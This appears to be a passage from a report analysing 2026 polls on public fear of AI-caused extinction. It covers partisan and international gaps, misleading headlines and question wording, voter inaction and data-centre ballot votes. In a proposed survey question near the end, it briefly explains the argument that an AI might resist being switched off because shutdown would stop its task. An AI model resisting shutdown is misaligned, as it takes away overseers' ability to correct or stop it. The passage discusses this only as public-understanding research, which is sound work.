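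Pollsters can reliably detect a change in public opinion only by repeating a question in the same words. Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI is rare. Pollsters did ask two questions both before and after the September warnings, and the answers hardly changed. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March, Quinnipiac found that 55 percent of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent did. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since they began asking in March, but the poll's margin of error is 3 points.

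Neither question is a good test of the warnings, because both are about AI's current effects on people's lives or society, and Coxon was talking about systems that don't exist yet. Someone could decide in September that superintelligence might kill everyone and still find AI useful at work. Most of the public may also have made up its mind earlier. Birnbaum reports an 11-point increase in expected harm between April 2025 and March 2026, well before Coxon was widely known. The Pew Research Center, whose figures SmarterArticles cites, found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026.

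The clearest change in concern about extinction was among liberals between 2023 and September 2026. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. The September news may explain some of the increase among liberals, but so may ChatGPT's successors, the attack on Hugging Face and other events since 2023.

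Other polls show a similar gap between the parties. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. The gap does not appear among the most frightened people. In Public First's poll, 17 percent of both Trump voters and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, as Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported.

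None of the five premises in the loss-of-control argument is obviously left-wing or right-wing. If people formed their opinions by examining those premises, the party gap that has appeared since 2023 would be surprising. The gap is easier to explain if many people follow politicians they already trust, such as Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, or Donald Trump, who calls the warnings a hoax. Democrats may also be quicker to believe that an industry needs regulating, which would produce a gap even if nobody followed a politician.

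The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is well placed to settle part of this. It asked 1,330 American adults the same core questions about AI in February and March as it asked 1,320 in June and July, using panels it recruits by random sampling. A third wave with the same wording would allow a much better comparison than any pair of polls in the table.

### Polls outside the United States

Public First asked its questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France on the same days, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. According to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax, 55 to 65 percent of respondents in these five countries and the United States, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none.

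Americans were unusually likely to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the United States, 17 percent thought so, compared with an average of 12 percent across all six countries, which implies an average of about 11 percent in the other five. Support for pausing development varied little, from 45 to 51 percent.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain after the same week of warnings. The similarity between countries makes it less likely that American politics or incidents account for most of the fear. But all six countries are rich and Western, and their newspapers reported many of the same statements by the same few people.

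### How wording and headlines enlarge a result

The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported Public First's results correctly but ran them under the line "About two-thirds of respondents warn of moderate risk". That figure combines the 26 percent of respondents who chose "moderate" with those who chose something worse, for a total of 63 percent. The line therefore overstates how many people chose "moderate" and understates how worried the others were. The word "warn" is also misleading, because respondents had only answered a question online.

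Landymore (2026) reported the same poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it, as when someone buys a smoke alarm in case of a house fire and still sleeps well. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans that spring to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54 percent chose "cautious" and 47 percent chose "concerned".

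An accurate headline can mislead too. In this poll, 37 percent said that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain, so the other 63 percent did not. "63 percent see at least a moderate risk" and "63 percent do not see a significant risk" are therefore both true, but few readers would guess that they describe the same answers. Printing the whole breakdown is safest. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* printed part of it in one short paragraph, giving the 63 percent figure and the shares who chose "significant risk" and "almost certain", but not the share who saw little or no risk. It also cautioned that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether AI will cause extinction.

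Much of the inflation happens earlier, when the pollster writes the question. On 10 September YouGov asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life" was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who thinks the chance is one in fifty could sensibly give either answer. Rethink Priorities noted a similar problem with asking how "concerned" people are, since respondents may take this to mean how likely the event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

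Poll results also depend on which answers are offered, not just on whether people respond with buttons or sliders. Public First offered a pause in development or continued development, and 48 percent of Americans chose the pause. When Quinnipiac included the option of slowing down, 47 percent chose it, and only 30 percent wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who chose the pause in the first poll may have wanted a slowdown and picked the nearest answer, so a campaigner who cites that poll to say that nearly half the country wants a pause may be overstating support for one.

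Naming AI in the question may also raise the share of people who say they are worried. In a YouGov survey published before the September warnings, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with the 46 percent who worried in 2023 that AI would. Because AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second unless concern had fallen in the meantime, and most other evidence suggests it had risen. Perhaps the word "AI" reminds people of a story that "a technology" does not.

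### Why people who expect extinction may do nothing about it

In The Argument's June poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2 percent did both. The title of Jain's piece says that the remaining 25 percent "don't care", which goes too far, because voters can care about issues outside their top two. Still, it is strange for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction to rank two other issues above it.

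Some of these answers may be what Rethink Priorities called "pseudo-opinions" in 2023, which people form when asked about a complicated and unfamiliar subject and may soon forget. Its own respondents' answers fit that description fairly well. It estimated that 67 percent of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. When it asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI. In an August 2025 poll that let 1,128 Americans choose up to three causes, nuclear war still led with 55 percent (YouGov, 2025).

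People can also sincerely believe in a danger and see nothing useful to do about it, as Theusch said. In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, so many worried voters had nobody to vote for on that issue. Few people reorganise their lives around a danger that may be decades away, and more than twice as many of Rethink Priorities' respondents expected extinction within 50 years as within 10.

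People who say AI may destroy humanity can keep using chatbots without contradicting themselves, though SmarterArticles finds the combination revealing. In the Yahoo News survey, 85 percent of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. A person who stopped using one would lose that help without changing the chance of extinction. People who are afraid of climate change still drive to work for much the same reason.

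The blog's other evidence is also weaker than it looks. About 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, in what PauseAI, a campaign group, called the largest AI safety protest so far. The turnout was tiny, but the march took place half a year before the September warnings, so it can't show how people responded to them. The blogger also notes that AI was missing from Gallup's March list of 16 national worries. Respondents rated the worries Gallup listed, so AI was missing because Gallup didn't ask about it.

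In November, American voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit the data centres that house AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), although the count includes a Kansas measure about battery storage. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but they were far from the top of the list when voters had to pick one most important issue. The economy came first and the state of democracy second.

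Fear of extinction probably had little to do with the data centre votes. In August, survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo had asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about building data centres in their communities, and to explain any opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale. The survey came before Coxon's thread, so these reasons may have changed by November. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group called the Alliance for Secure AI, says data centres represent people's fear that AI will replace them, but his job gives him a reason to see it that way.

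The votes count against the idea that Americans are too apathetic to act on AI. Voters acted when they had a specific, local yes-or-no question, which they could answer without knowing anything about alignment.

### Questions that would test whether people know the argument

The data centre survey also shows how a pollster could measure understanding, by asking people for their reasons and recording what they say. A poll about extinction could do the same and then check whether people can recognise and use the argument, and five questions would be enough to cover much of this.

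1. "Some scientists say that advanced AI could cause human extinction. As far as you know, what reasons do they give?" Respondents answer in their own words.
2. "Why do some researchers think an AI system might resist being switched off?" The choices are that it would hate people, that it would become conscious and want freedom, that being off would stop it from finishing its task, that a criminal would have told it to, and "don't know".
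3. "Are the people who give these warnings mainly worried about today's chatbots, or about much more capable systems that companies may build later?"
4. "Suppose engineers could reliably check what goals an AI system had. Would you be more worried about AI, less worried, or about the same?"
5. "What reasons do experts give for thinking that extinction from AI is unlikely?"

Coders could record which of the five premises appear in each answer to the first question, with separate codes for misuse and the gradual loss of influence. The answer "robots take over" would state only the conclusion. The answer "we can't tell what it wants, and it might not let us turn it off" would give most of the argument without technical terms.

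The second question needs a correction for guessing. Suppose 40 percent of respondents chose the right answer, and everybody who didn't know it picked one of the four reasons at random. A quarter of those who guessed would be right by luck, so the share who knew the answer, *k*, would satisfy *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.4, which makes *k* 20 percent. Offering "don't know" as an option reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate it.

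The fourth question has no right answer, but it would do much more to separate the two groups in Quinnipiac's split than asking which danger worries them more. People who accept the loss-of-control argument should become less worried if engineers can check a system's goals, while people who fear terrorists or scammers have little reason to. If most people who say they fear autonomous agents answered "about the same", they would probably be afraid of something other than misaligned goals.

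Pollsters should also put these questions to people who dismiss the danger. A sceptic who can explain why a system might resist shutdown, and why they doubt it would, understands the warning better than a frightened person who can't do either. The first question should come before the others because the answer choices in the second reveal part of the argument. A pollster who also wanted to measure worry could ask half the sample about it before these questions and the other half afterwards. Any difference between the halves would show how a few minutes of thinking about the reasons had changed people's level of worry.
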